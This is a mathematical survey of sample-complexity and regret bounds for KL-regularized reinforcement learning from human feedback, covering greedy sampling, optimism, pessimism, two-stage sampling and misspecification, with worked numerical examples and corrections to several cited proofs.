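This is exact for any estimate. With several prompts, we average both sides over them. If the errors are much smaller than β, the variance hardly changes along the path and the loss is close to Var_π*(Δ)/(2β). Halving small errors therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter. For errors of any size, the loss is at most the largest variance on the path divided by 2β, because the weights t integrate to one half.

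The earlier 0.9/0.1 policy is an example. With β = 0.5 and true rewards of 1 and 0, it is the Gibbs policy for a reward estimate that gives the better response 1.10 instead of 1. Its loss is 0.0009, while the separate bounds on the two averages add up to 0.18, nearly 200 times as much.

The derivatives of Λ also locate the waste in the older argument. Integrating the derivative of E_π_t[Δ] gives

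E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ] = (1/β) ∫₀¹ Var_π_t(Δ) dt,

which is the same integral without the weight t. For small errors it is only twice the true loss. So the inequality at the start of the older analysis is already quadratic in the error, and the slow rate comes entirely from taking absolute values afterwards.

The KL penalty reduces the loss from misranking two nearly tied responses. Suppose two responses are equally likely under π_ref and have true rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, but the estimated rewards are swapped. Without a penalty, the learner moves all its probability to the worse response and loses 0.02. At β = 0.5, the mistake moves only 0.02 of the probability, and the loss is 0.0004. If the gap and the error are both half as large, the unpenalized loss halves to 0.01, while the penalized loss falls to 0.0001. The penalty makes the amount of misplaced probability proportional to the error.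 The loss per unit of misplaced probability is also proportional to the error, so the total loss scales with the square of the error.

Zhao and colleagues derived the quadratic bound slightly differently. Their Lemma 3.9 states, in the notation used here, that the loss equals Var_π_γ(Δ)/β for some γ between 0 and 1, and is therefore at most E_π_γ[Δ²]/β. The printed equality is missing a factor of γ. Applying the mean value theorem to the loss along the path gives (γ/β) Var_π_γ(Δ), and the γ appears in their proof. The inequality is still correct because γ is at most 1. For small errors γ is about one half, so the bound overstates the loss by a factor of about two, and by more if the errors have a large common component, which adds to the mean square but not to the variance.

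### Moving the variance onto reference samples

The variances in the formula are taken under policies π_t that generated none of the data and, except at t = 1, depend on the unknown reward. The density-ratio bound solves this problem because it applies to every π_t. Each π_t is the Gibbs policy for the reward r + tΔ, which equals the weighted average (1 − t)r + t·r̂. If r and r̂ both lie between 0 and R, so does this average, and no response is more than exp(R/β) times as likely under π_t as under π_ref.

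A variance is the smallest mean squared distance from any constant. Taking the constant m = E_ref[Δ],

Var_π_t(Δ) ≤ E_π_t[(Δ − m)²] ≤ exp(R/β) E_ref[(Δ − m)²] = exp(R/β) Var_ref(Δ).

Together with the integral, this gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [exp(R/β)/(2β)] · Var_ref(Δ).

The developer can measure or bound every term on the right-hand side without knowing π*. The reward estimate has to stay within the reward's range, but clipping it can ensure that.

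The proof must bound the density ratio of every policy that a wrong reward estimate can lead to, not just that of π*. In the running example at β = 0.1, the largest ratio of π* is 957. But an estimate might give reward 1 only to a response with a reference probability of one in a million, and the Gibbs policy for that estimate has a ratio of 21,552. The bound exp(R/β) holds for all of these policies.

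Earlier results that didn't use the Gibbs form this way had to assume coverage to get the fast rate. For example, Zhao and colleagues define C as the largest density ratio between π_ref and any policy within a KL divergence of 2R/β from it, and obtain a sample complexity of order C/(βε). Every policy on the path from π* to π̂ is a Gibbs policy, so exp(R/β) can replace C.

### From regression error to the fast rate

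What remains is to bound the error on reference data. Suppose the developer has n rated responses from π_ref, the ratings lie between 0 and R, and r̂ is the least-squares choice from N candidate reward functions, one of which is the true r. Theorists call this last condition realizability. Since r̂ fits the ratings at least as well as r does, expanding the squares gives

Σ Δ(a_i)² ≤ 2 Σ Δ(a_i) ξ_i,

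where ξ_i is the noise in the i-th rating. For any one candidate, the noise terms largely cancel, and the sum on the right is of order R times the square root of the sum on the left. Allowing for the worst of the N candidates adds a factor of about √ln(N/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Dividing both sides by the square root shows that the total squared error is at most of order R² ln(N/δ), however many samples there are. The mean squared error therefore falls like 1/n.

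Another concentration argument carries this bound from the sampled responses to π_ref itself. Combining the lemmas of Zhao and colleagues gives a mean squared error of at most about 43R² ln(2N/δ)/n, and hence

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 21.5 · R² exp(R/β) ln(2N/δ) / (βn).

With n samples, the loss is of order exp(R/β)/(βn), so reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of exp(R/β)/(βε) samples. Both quantities depend on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. For an infinite class, the proof uses a finite set of functions chosen so that every function in the class is close to one of them.

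With R = 1, a thousand candidates, δ = 0.05 and a target loss of ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 62,000 samples at β = 1 and five billion at β = 0.1. Reducing the target loss to 0.001 increases both counts only tenfold, whereas a slow-rate count would grow a hundredfold. The improved slow-rate count, C/ε² with the same C = exp(R/β), is about β/ε times the fast-rate count, so the fast rate is an advantage only when ε is smaller than β.

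The exponential factor partly reflects real amplification of errors. Suppose that in the running example, at β = 0.1, the reward estimate is perfect except that it gives reward 1 to some bad responses with a total reference probability of one in a million. The mean squared error on reference data is then 10⁻⁶. The policy π̂ returns these responses about once in a thousand samples, and its loss is 0.00086, or 860 times that error. The general bound allows a factor of 110,000 because it has to hold for every problem with the same R and β.

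### Greedy sampling

The argument contains no correction for uncertainty, so it applies to a learner that simply acts on its current estimate. Wu and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for comparison data. It starts with π_ref as the current policy and repeats the following steps for T rounds:

1. Draw a prompt, then one response from the current policy and one from π_ref.
2. Ask a person which response is better.
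3. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far.
4. Make the Gibbs policy of the new estimate the current policy.

Earlier algorithms with guarantees of this kind used optimism or chose the second response to be especially informative. Both methods require a measure of uncertainty for each response, which takes a lot of computation for anything beyond simple models. Greedy sampling avoids this computation because it needs only the estimate.

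In an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy learner may never retry the better of two options if its first ratings are poor. A Gibbs policy never stops sampling a response that π_ref can produce, because it gives each one at least exp(−R/β) times its reference probability. This protection weakens as β shrinks. Suppose π_ref gives two responses equally often, the learner gets one rating per round for a response from the current policy, and its estimates are backwards, with 1 for the worse response and 0 for the better. At β = 1, the policy still returns the better response in 27% of rounds, but at β = 0.1 it does so about once in 22,000 rounds. As a further safeguard, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues draws one response in every pair from π_ref.

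For Bradley-Terry comparisons with rewards between 0 and 1, their regret bound is

(4/β) exp(2/β + 1) · d · ln(NT/δ).

Here d is the eluder dimension of the reward class, which measures how long a sequence of comparisons can be if each one reveals a disagreement between candidate rewards that the earlier ones did not. For a linear reward with k parameters, d is of order k ln T, so the regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T. Without a KL penalty, the usual worst-case regret is of order √T.

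The exponent is 2/β because this proof moves the error from a policy on the path to the current policy, and two Gibbs policies can differ by a factor of exp(2R/β). The factor in front of d is 80 at β = 1 and about 5 · 10¹⁰ at β = 0.1. The loss in a single round can't exceed 2 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so at β = 0.1 the theorem's bound is trivial until T reaches the tens of billions.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension for a learner that receives one rating per round. Their regret bound is of order

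(1/β) exp(2/β) · ln T · ln(NT/δ).

The proof uses coverage more directly. After k rounds, all the data come from earlier Gibbs policies, and the total squared error under those policies is of order ln(NT/δ). Each earlier policy covers every policy on the path from π* to the current policy with a density ratio of at most exp(2/β). The mean squared error on the path is therefore of order exp(2/β) ln(NT/δ)/k, and the loss in the next round is at most 1/β times that. Summing 1/k over the rounds gives the factor ln T. A large eluder dimension of the reward class no longer worsens the bound, though according to Wang and colleagues, adding optimism gives a better bound when β is small.

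### The offline guarantee

In the offline version, the developer fits a reward to a fixed set of comparisons and uses its Gibbs policy. Wu and colleagues prove that the policy is ε-optimal with high probability if the number of comparisons is at least

(6/β) exp(2/β + 1) · C · ln(N/δ)/ε.

The constant C in this formula is the largest ratio of a response pair's probability under π_ref to its probability under the distribution that produced the data. C equals 1 if both responses came from π_ref. The data have to cover the reference policy, and the density-ratio bound then guarantees that they also cover the optimal policy.

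The constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt is not a problem here either. If a and b are two independent reference responses, the mean of (Δ(a) − Δ(b))² is exactly 2 Var_ref(Δ), so comparisons provide the kind of accuracy the loss formula requires. Wu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by subtracting the average error under π_ref from the estimate, which leaves its Gibbs policy unchanged.

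The proof introduces a factor of exp(2/β), but exp(1/β) is enough, because one of the two responses in that step already comes from π_ref and only the other needs a change of distribution. The table shows the factor that multiplies C · ln(N/δ)/ε, both as stated and with this change.

| β | As stated, (6/β) exp(2/β + 1) | With exp(1/β + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 1,781 | 241 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 million | 12,103 |
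| 0.1 | 7.9 · 10¹⁰ | 3.6 million |

For C = 1, a thousand candidate rewards, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the stated bound requires about 119,000 comparisons at β = 1 (η = 1 in the paper's notation) and 78 trillion at β = 0.1 (η = 10). Changing the exponent reduces the second figure to 3.6 billion. Either way, an ordinary preference dataset could be large enough at β = 1 but would be far too small at β = 0.1.

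The proof does not justify the constant 6 because it makes a mistake when converting errors in win probabilities into errors in rewards. The Bradley-Terry curve has a slope of at least 1/(2e) when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the proof should multiply the squared errors by (2e)², but it multiplies them by 2e. Correcting this makes the constant nearly four times as large and does not change how the bound depends on ε or β.

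With general preferences, where no reward exists, the policy is the estimated Nash equilibrium. Wu and colleagues again obtain a sample complexity of order 1/ε, which they describe as the first for this model, but the exponential is far worse. An error in the estimated win probabilities now also changes the opponent's policy, so the proof applies the density-ratio bound several times over. The condition on the number of comparisons becomes

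(8/β) [exp(2/β) + (4/β²) exp(8/β)] · C · ln(N/δ)/ε.

The factor in front of C is about 95,000 at β = 1 and about 2 · 10³⁹ at β = 0.1. The factor in the online theorem for general preferences also becomes very large when β is small. It is exp(1/β) in the main text, but the explicit constant at the end of the proof contains exp(9/β).

### What the simulations test

Wu and colleagues compare greedy sampling with optimistic methods in small synthetic problems. Each problem has six fixed actions, each a random vector of dimension 5, and every round has a new random context of the same dimension. In the Bradley-Terry version, a 5 × 5 matrix determines the reward for each context and action. The optimistic baselines add a bonus of 0.3 or 0.5 times a standard uncertainty measure for linear models to the estimated reward. For general preferences, a 5 × 5 × 5 array determines the win probabilities,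 and the baselines choose the second response by a small tournament among candidates from the current policy. All these comparisons use β = 1, with five repetitions each.

The regret curves of the greedy and optimistic methods have nearly the same shape, but greedy sampling has slightly higher regret as the rounds go on. This agrees with the theory, in which the regret bound for greedy sampling has the same dependence on T but a worse constant.

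But β = 1 is a mild case. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no action can be more than 2.72 times as likely under the optimal policy as under π_ref. If π_ref chooses uniformly among six actions, and one has reward 1 while the others have reward 0, the optimal policy chooses the best action only 35% of the time. By the Hoeffding bound from the second section, a learner that stayed at π_ref forever would lose at most 0.125 per round. Such a problem is easy for greedy sampling, and every policy it can choose explores well. In an additional experiment, the greedy algorithm still converges at β = 1/2 and β = 1/3, but the largest possible density ratio is only about 20. None of the simulations uses a β near 0.1, where a greedy learner might take very long to discover a mistake.

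The simulations therefore support the claim that greedy sampling works when the penalty is strong. They can't show whether the exponential factor describes real behaviour at small β or only reflects a weakness of the proof, and Wu and colleagues leave that question open.

### Two different exponentials

The 2/β in the factor exp(2/β + 1) in the Bradley-Terry bounds comes from density ratios between policies, and the 1 comes from the Bradley-Terry factor in the first section. The Bradley-Terry factor is of order exp(R) for a general range R, and is a small constant here only because R = 1. Zhao and colleagues' theorem for comparisons has a factor of exp(R), where their theorem for direct ratings has only R².

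If the better response wins with probability q, the information one comparison gives about the reward gap is q(1 − q), which is close to exp(−gap) for large gaps. Estimating a gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 comparisons if the true gap is 1, 15,000 if it is 5, and 2.2 million if it is 10.

The two factors can be large or small independently of each other.

| R | β | Density-ratio factor, exp(R/β) | Bradley-Terry factor, exp(R) |
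|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 22,026 |
| 10 | 1 | 22,026 | 22,026 |

At β = 1 they are equal, which may be one reason for the confusion. With ratings, multiplying all rewards and β by the same number doesn't change the problem, so only R/β matters, apart from the units of the loss. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the unit of reward for comparisons, because a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of winning. Raising β reduces the density-ratio factor but can't make lopsided comparisons more informative.

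### Removing the Bradley-Terry exponential

How much a comparison reveals depends on which two responses the learner submits, so choosing better pairs can avoid exp(R) scaling. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that drawing the second response from π_ref is a poor choice when rewards vary widely. Suppose two candidate responses have rewards 9 and 10 above that of a typical reference response. Their chances of beating it differ by only 0.008 percentage points, so comparisons with π_ref almost never reveal which candidate is better. Against a response whose reward is 1 below the weaker candidate's, their chances are 73% and 88%.

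Greedy sampling, as Wu and colleagues define it, draws the second response from π_ref. This is harmless when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because neither response can win more than 73% of the time. If rewards spanned a range of 10, most of the algorithm's comparisons would have a nearly certain winner.

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO, updates the source of the second response in stages. In each stage it holds this source fixed and trains a policy to win against it, with an optimistic bonus on the win probability instead of on the reward. The trained policy then becomes the source for the next stage. A lemma connects winning with reward. If a response a is at most 1 better than the comparison response b, and a* is the best response, then

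r(a*) − r(a) ≤ 20R · [P(a* ≻ b) − P(a ≻ b)].

If the comparison response is good enough, the reward shortfall is therefore at most a constant multiple of R times the shortfall in win probability, with no factor exponential in R. The comparison response is not good enough at first, but a policy that reliably beats a poor source must exceed that source's reward by some constant amount, so the source gets close to the optimum after about R stages.

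The resulting sample complexity is of order

d · R⁷ ln(N/δ)/ε²,

where d is the number of features in a linear model of the win probabilities. An appendix extends the analysis beyond linear models. The dependence on R is now polynomial, which answers a question that earlier work had left open. In practical terms, the improvement begins late. If the older factor is exactly exp(R) and constants are equal, R⁷ is the larger of the two for every R between about 1.2 and 21. At R = 10, it is ten million, compared with 22,026.

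This theorem also bounds a different loss, the shortfall in raw reward from the best response. It requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T and gives only the slow rate. It therefore does not show that a loss of order 1/n in the regularized objective is compatible with a polynomial dependence on R. The bound does avoid a factor of exp(R/β), but it relies on optimism and on the assumption that the unpenalized optimum has a moderate KL divergence from π_ref.

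Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version of SE-POPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with three rounds of training and a reward model in place of human judges. On held-out prompts from the training distribution, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier optimistic method, and 72.4% for iterative DPO, which has no bonus. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark with a different judge, their length-adjusted scores were 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1, respectively. The gains over XPO are small, and both optimistic methods produced slightly longer responses than DPO.

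A separate experiment ran iterative DPO in two ways, drawing both responses from the current policy or drawing one from the current policy and one from the starting model. After three rounds, the win rates against the starting model were 91.2% and 89.4%, respectively. The printed table gives an average reward of −2.63 when both responses came from the current policy and −0.02 when one came from the starting model, but these two numbers are probably swapped. The accompanying text describes the opposite result, and the main results table lists −0.02 for iterative DPO after three rounds, with an almost identical win rate of 91.3%. If they are swapped, drawing the second response from the starting model lowered the average reward by about 2.6 but the win rate by only 1.8 percentage points. One would expect this from the flat tail of the Bradley-Terry curve, where a policy that already wins nine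 times in ten learns little from beating the same opponent again.

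## Whether the exponential factor can be avoided

A learner that only rates samples from π_ref cannot avoid the factor exp(R/β) in general, because the optimal policy may give high probability to a response that π_ref almost never produces. A learner that chooses what to try, or that has data from a better source, can replace the factor with a measure of how hard the reward is to learn or how well the data cover π*. These measures are sometimes small, but they can grow exponentially in 1/β. Below, rewards lie between 0 and 1 unless a formula contains R.

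### A good response at the limit of the bound

The following example is a direct calculation, not a published result. Suppose a prompt has one good response g with reward 1, and all other responses have reward 0. The reference policy gives g a probability of exp(−1/β), which is 0.000045 at β = 0.1. In the Gibbs formula, g has a weight of 1 and the other responses have a combined weight of almost 1. The optimal policy therefore returns g about half the time, and the soft value is about β ln 2.

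A learner that only rates samples from π_ref needs exp(1/β) samples on average to draw g, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Until then, its data are the same as if every response had reward 0. If it stays at π_ref, it loses about β ln 2 ≈ 0.07, the most that fine-tuning could gain on this prompt.

Guessing recovers only part of the loss. A learner that knows which response, g, might be good could raise its probability without evidence. But whatever probability it picks, it loses at least 0.044 either when g is good or when g is bad. If many rare responses might be the good one, the learner has to spread the added probability over all of them.

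The number of samples needed also depends on the target loss ε. Suppose the reference probability of g in the example is instead (ε/β) · exp(−1/β), with ε well below β. Staying at π_ref then loses about ε, and seeing g takes (β/ε) · exp(1/β) draws on average, or about 220,000 for β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. The previous section's guarantee for reference samples was of order exp(1/β)/(βε). A learner that samples only from π_ref therefore cannot avoid the exponential or the 1/ε, and the guarantee can be improved by at most a factor of about 1/β².

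### What this means for greedy sampling

Greedy sampling updates its policy after every round, so it can move away from π_ref. In the example, however, it can stay at π_ref until g is sampled. Suppose there are two candidate rewards, the true one and one that gives every response 0. Both fit the ratings perfectly before g is sampled. If the fitting procedure returns the all-zero candidate, the greedy policy stays at π_ref for about 22,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and accumulates a regret of about 1,500. A learner that averages past ratings and counts an untried response as 0 behaves the same way.

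The example partly settles whether greedy sampling needs its exponential factor, a question Wu and colleagues leave open. Any guarantee that holds for every best-fitting estimate must allow for regret of order β exp(1/β), even with only two candidates. Using comparison data only halves the wait for g to appear, because both responses in each pair come from π_ref until then in Wu and colleagues' algorithm.

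At β = 0.1, the factor (1/β) exp(2/β) in the later regret bound of Wang and colleagues is about 4.9 billion, ignoring logarithmic factors. The example requires a factor of only about 1,500, so it does not show whether the exponent must be 2/β or could be 1/β. Wang and colleagues also mention a guarantee for greedy sampling under a condition on how well the data cover response features, which they do not consider directly comparable with their own because the assumptions differ.

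If the learner had broken the tie in favour of the other candidate, it would have sampled g half the time from the first round. Breaking such ties in favour of the higher reward is a simple form of optimism.

### Two-stage sampling

Zhao and colleagues sample in two stages so that the coverage coefficient does not multiply the whole sample count. The learner first collects m rated responses from π_ref, fits a reward r̂₀ by least squares, and forms the Gibbs policy π̂₀ of r̂₀. It then collects n rated responses from π̂₀, fits a new reward r̂ to both sets of data, and returns the Gibbs policy of r̂.

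By the definition of D², the coverage coefficient of the reward class, the largest squared error after the first stage is of order D² R² ln(N/δ)/m, where N is the number of candidate rewards and δ the permitted failure probability. With

m of order D² R² ln(N/δ)/β²,

the estimate r̂₀ is within β of the true reward on every response.

At that accuracy, the exponential in the Gibbs formula changes the probabilities by at most a constant factor. The final estimate r̂ also uses the first-stage data, so it is also within β of the truth everywhere, as is every reward between r̂ and the truth. Each of these rewards differs from r̂₀ by at most 2β. Replacing r̂₀ with any of them therefore changes exp(r/β) by a factor of at most e² in either direction, and the same is true of the normalizer. So for every β, no response is more than e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely under any policy on the path from π* to the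 final policy as it is under π̂₀.

The quadratic bound on the loss now needs only the mean squared error under π̂₀, multiplied by a constant and by 1/β. Since the second stage samples from π̂₀, a loss of order ε takes

n of order R² ln(N/δ)/(βε).

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total sample count is D²/β² + 1/(βε). With D² = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, each term is 1,000. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises the second term to 10,000 and leaves the first unchanged. If the coverage factor D² also multiplied the second term, that term would be 100,000.

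The second term is of the best possible order. Zhao and colleagues prove that when β < 1/4 and ε < 1/256, for every algorithm there is a problem on which it needs at least min(ln N/(βε), ln N/ε²) samples, up to constants. When β > ε, this minimum is ln N/(βε).

Two-stage sampling also has the practical advantage of changing the data-collecting policy only once. Zhao and colleagues note that some earlier methods that combine offline and online data need on the order of A rounds, where A is the number of possible actions. People's ratings are slow to collect, so a developer may prefer to gather them in two large batches.

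### When the coefficient D² is large

The condition behind D² applies to every response, including ones that no sensible policy would return. For a reward that is linear in k features, there is always a sampling distribution, called a G-optimal design, that achieves a D² of order k by representing every direction in the feature space well. But developers do not choose π_ref to do this. Suppose one feature records whether a proof uses an unusual technique, and the technique appears in one reference response in a million. If nothing else in the data reveals that feature's weight, D² is at least about a million.

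In the example with the rare good response, the two candidate rewards differ only on g, so D² = exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, D² is about 22,026, and the first stage takes about D²/β², or 2.2 million samples. This is expected, because all first-stage samples come from π_ref and the learner can't steer towards a response it has never seen. Ji and colleagues describe D² as a constant that depends on the problem and might be arbitrarily large. Two-stage sampling therefore helps when the reward class lets ratings of common responses determine the rewards of rare ones.

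The other guarantee by Zhao and colleagues is of order C/(βε), so coverage multiplies the fast rate. C is the largest density ratio within a "KL ball", the set of policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2R/β. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether coverage can enter as an added term here too. The two-stage argument requires the first estimate to be accurate on every response, but a bound on density ratios controls only the average error under each policy.

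C can also be very large, because the ball can include policies like the odd-response policy from the first section. At β = 0.1, the ball has a radius of 20. A policy that copies π_ref 99% of the time, and otherwise returns a 200-token string whose probability under π_ref is 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, has a KL divergence of about 18, so it is in the ball. Its density ratio on that string is 10⁷⁹⁸. For long responses, exp(1/β) is therefore a much better constant than C.

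### Optimism

Optimistic learners add a bonus to the estimated reward of each response about which they are uncertain. The algorithm KL-UCB (for "upper confidence bound") comes from *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Ji and colleagues write out a version for a finite set of K actions. After n ratings of an action, its estimated reward is the average rating plus

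√(2 ln(TK/δ)/n),

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. An untried action counts as if n were 1. The learner samples its next action from the Gibbs policy of these raised estimates. With high probability, no estimate is below the true reward.

The regret bound then needs no change of distribution between Gibbs policies. Let Δ be the estimate minus the true reward, and let π_t be the Gibbs policy of r + tΔ, as in the derivation of the quadratic loss. Differentiating with respect to t gives

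d/dt E_π_t[Δ²] = (1/β) Cov_π_t(Δ², Δ).

If Δ is never negative, Δ² rises whenever Δ does, so the covariance is at least 0. The mean squared error grows along the path from π* to the learner's policy π̂ and is largest at π̂. Hence

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[Δ²]/(2β).

The error on the right is an average over the responses that the learner samples. If the loss in a round is large, the learner is likely to sample a response whose estimate is much too high, and the rating will reduce that estimate. The proof in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* uses the same monotonicity.

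Greedy sampling has no such protection against underestimates. When the all-zero estimate is wrong about g, the mean squared error is 0.000045 under the learner's policy and about 0.5 under π*. A proof that uses only the first number must multiply it by a density ratio to bound the loss.

KL-UCB works well in the rare-response example. Suppose there are two responses, g and a bad one, with T = 10,000 rounds, δ = 0.05, β = 0.1 and noiseless ratings. Both estimates start at the cap of 1. The bad response's estimate falls to 0.41 after 150 ratings and 0.32 after 250, while the estimate for g stays at 1, so the policy shifts towards g. The learner has an even chance of having tried g after about 150 rounds and a 97% chance after 250. A greedy learner needs about 22,000 rounds on average.

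For a general reward class, the bonus for response a to prompt x is a multiple of

the largest value of |f(x,a) − h(x,a)| / √(λ + Σ (f − h)²) over pairs f, h in the class,

where the sum runs over all past data and λ is a positive constant. The bonus is large if two candidates agree on the data so far but disagree about this response. As Ji and colleagues report it, the regret is of order

(1/β) · d · ln N · ln T,

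where d is the eluder dimension. Going from β = 1 to β = 0.1 increases this bound tenfold, while exp(2/β) grows by a factor of about 66 million.

Wang and colleagues compare the guarantees for optimism and greedy sampling, and extend the optimistic approach to both kinds of preference feedback. For direct ratings, the main difference is that the greedy bound has exp(2/β) ln T where the optimistic bound has d. With d = 10,000 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the greedy bound is smaller when β is above about 0.30, ignoring constants. This threshold is higher for smaller d.

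The eluder dimension can also be exponential in 1/β. Suppose there are M rare responses, each with reference probability exp(−1/β), and exactly one of them is good. If their rewards are unrelated and the learner doesn't know which one is good, it has to try about half of them on average, whatever method it uses. M can be as large as exp(1/β), since the probabilities can't sum to more than 1. Optimism therefore avoids the exponential only if there are few rare candidates, or if ratings of some responses rule out many others. With unrelated rewards, d is of the order of the number of responses times ln T, which is too large to be a useful bound for text of any length.

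### Pessimism with fixed data

With a fixed dataset, a learner cannot test its high estimates, so optimism is dangerous. Pessimism lowers each estimate by a measure of uncertainty so that, with high probability, none is above the true reward. Δ is then never positive, and the covariance in the derivative above is at most 0. The mean squared error is now largest at the other end of the path:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[Δ²]/(2β).

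Only errors on responses that π* returns count towards the bound, so the dataset has to cover π* but not the learned policy or the other policies on the path. If C* is the largest ratio of a response's probability under π* to its probability in the data, the sample complexity is of order C*/(βε), up to factors for the complexity of the reward. Wu and colleagues credit a 2025 analysis by Qingyue Zhao and others with a pessimistic guarantee of order 1/ε under such single-policy coverage, but note that its method has to solve optimization problems that are often computationally demanding.

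If the data come from π_ref, C* is the true optimum's largest density ratio, which is at most 1/p, where p is the best-response mass. The guarantee for the plain estimate still contains the factor exp(1/β), because a wrong estimate can lead to a policy with a much higher ratio. Pessimism makes this unlikely because it gives low estimates to responses with few ratings.

A better dataset can reduce C* much further. In the running example, suppose half the data come from π_ref and the other half are good responses from another source, in the same proportions relative to one another as under π_ref. At β = 0.1, this mixture reduces C* from 957 to 1.9.

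Pessimism does not help with the rare good response g if the data are reference samples. Until g appears in the data, its pessimistic estimate is 0 and the policy stays at π_ref. The bound no longer has an explicit exponential factor, but in this problem the exponential remains in C*, which is about 11,000 at β = 0.1.

The difference between plain and pessimistic estimates is larger when a decision has several steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) studies both on a fixed set of recorded runs of H steps each. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of how much reward, net of the KL penalty, will follow each action in each state. Whenever a recorded run takes an action in a state, the algorithm moves the corresponding entry towards the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The regularized objective uses the soft value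 of that state instead of the maximum over actions.

Without pessimism, the sample complexity is of order

(1/β) exp(H(H+1)/β) · H⁸ · S · A · C*/ε,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and C* compares how often π* and the recorded policy visit each state and action. For a single step, the exponential is exp(2/β), the same as in the greedy bounds for rewards between 0 and 1. With five steps it is exp(30/β), which is already about 10¹³ at β = 1.

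The exponential factor enters the proof twice. An error in one step's table passes to the previous step through the soft value, and bounding it there requires a density ratio between Gibbs policies. Converting the table errors into a loss also requires density ratios, because the learned policy visits different states than π* does. Multiplying these factors over the steps gives exp(H(H+1)/β).

The pessimistic version subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n at the n-th visit to an entry, and never lets an entry decrease. Its sample complexity is of order H⁷ · S · A · C*/(βε), with no exponential factor. The soft value is a convex function of the estimates, and its gradient at the true values is π*. If no estimate is above the true value, the error in the soft value is therefore at most the estimates' average error under π*, and the bound involves no density ratio between Gibbs policies. Because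 entries never decrease, the final error is no larger than the average error over the run, which reduces the bound by a factor of H.

A developer could instead keep exp(H(H+1)/β) small by choosing β of order H². Hao and colleagues warn that this changes the objective and may leave almost nothing to learn. With five steps, a total reward of up to 5, and β = 30, the exponential is only e, but by Hoeffding's lemma the reference policy is already within about 0.1 of the optimum.

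Hao and colleagues also point to an analysis of single-step zero-sum games that avoids an explicit exponential factor without pessimism. In these games, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the analysis uses this antisymmetry to limit which estimation errors matter. Hao and colleagues say their own problem lacks this special structure.

### When no candidate reward is right

The guarantees so far assume that the true reward is among the candidates. If every candidate is a linear function of some features and the true reward is not, some error will remain however much data the learner collects. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, measure this by ζ, the largest error over all prompts and responses of the best candidate. Their version of KL-UCB adds ζ to the bonus, which keeps the estimates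 optimistic. Its regret is of order

(1/β) · [d · ln(NT/δ) + ζ²T].

The new term adds a loss of order ζ²/β in every round. It is quadratic in ζ for the same reason that the fast rate is quadratic in the estimation error. Any estimate within ζ of the truth everywhere has an error variance of at most ζ², so its Gibbs policy loses at most ζ²/(2β). For ζ = 0.05, this bound is 0.00125 at β = 1 and 0.0125 at β = 0.1. Without a penalty, a learner that picks the response with the highest estimate could lose up to 2ζ = 0.1. The penalty's advantage disappears as β shrinks, and below β = ζ/4 the quadratic bound exceeds 2ζ.

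For problems with H steps, the additional term is of order H³ζ²T/β. The candidates must then approximate the reward plus the expected soft value of the next state, for each soft value the algorithm computes.

The algorithm requires ζ as an input. If ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several guesses, each a fixed multiple of the last, and using a model-selection procedure to choose among them. A harder problem is that ζ measures the worst-case error. If every candidate is wrong by 0.5 on a single response, ζ is at least 0.5, even if no reasonable policy returns that response. Hong and colleagues leave heavy-tailed errors to future work, along with a measure that counts errors only on responses the policy returns.

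The next table compares the bounds for rewards between 0 and 1. It leaves out constants, logarithms of the number of candidates and, for Q-learning, powers of H and the numbers of states and actions. The last column gives the exponential and coverage factors for the example with the rare good response, with β = 0.1, H = 1 and all offline data drawn from π_ref.

| Method | Main condition | Samples for loss ε, or regret over T rounds | Factor in the example |
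|---|---|---|---|
| Plain estimate from π_ref samples | bounded reward | exp(1/β)/(βε) | 22,026 |
| Same, with KL-ball coverage | ratio at most C in the ball | C/(βε) | 22,026 |
| Two-stage sampling | finite D² | D²/β² + 1/(βε) | 22,026, first term only |
| Greedy sampling, direct ratings | bounded reward | regret exp(2/β) ln²T/β | 4.9 · 10⁸ |
| KL-UCB | eluder dimension d | regret d ln T/β | none; d is of order ln T |
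| KL-UCB with an imperfect class | best candidate within ζ | regret (d ln T + ζ²T)/β | as above |
| Q-learning on fixed data | data cover π* | exp(H(H+1)/β) C*/(βε) | 5 · 10¹² |
| Same, with pessimism | data cover π* | C*/(βε) | 11,013 |

### Few ratings, many draws

These bounds limit the number of ratings needed, but not the computation needed to find the policies and sample from them. Zhao and colleagues assume an oracle that returns the Gibbs policy of any candidate reward, and name rejection sampling as one way to approximate it. Hong and colleagues assume routines that fit the reward and compute the bonus, and describe their guarantees as statistical. Producing the right responses can take exponential computation even when very few ratings are enough to learn the reward.

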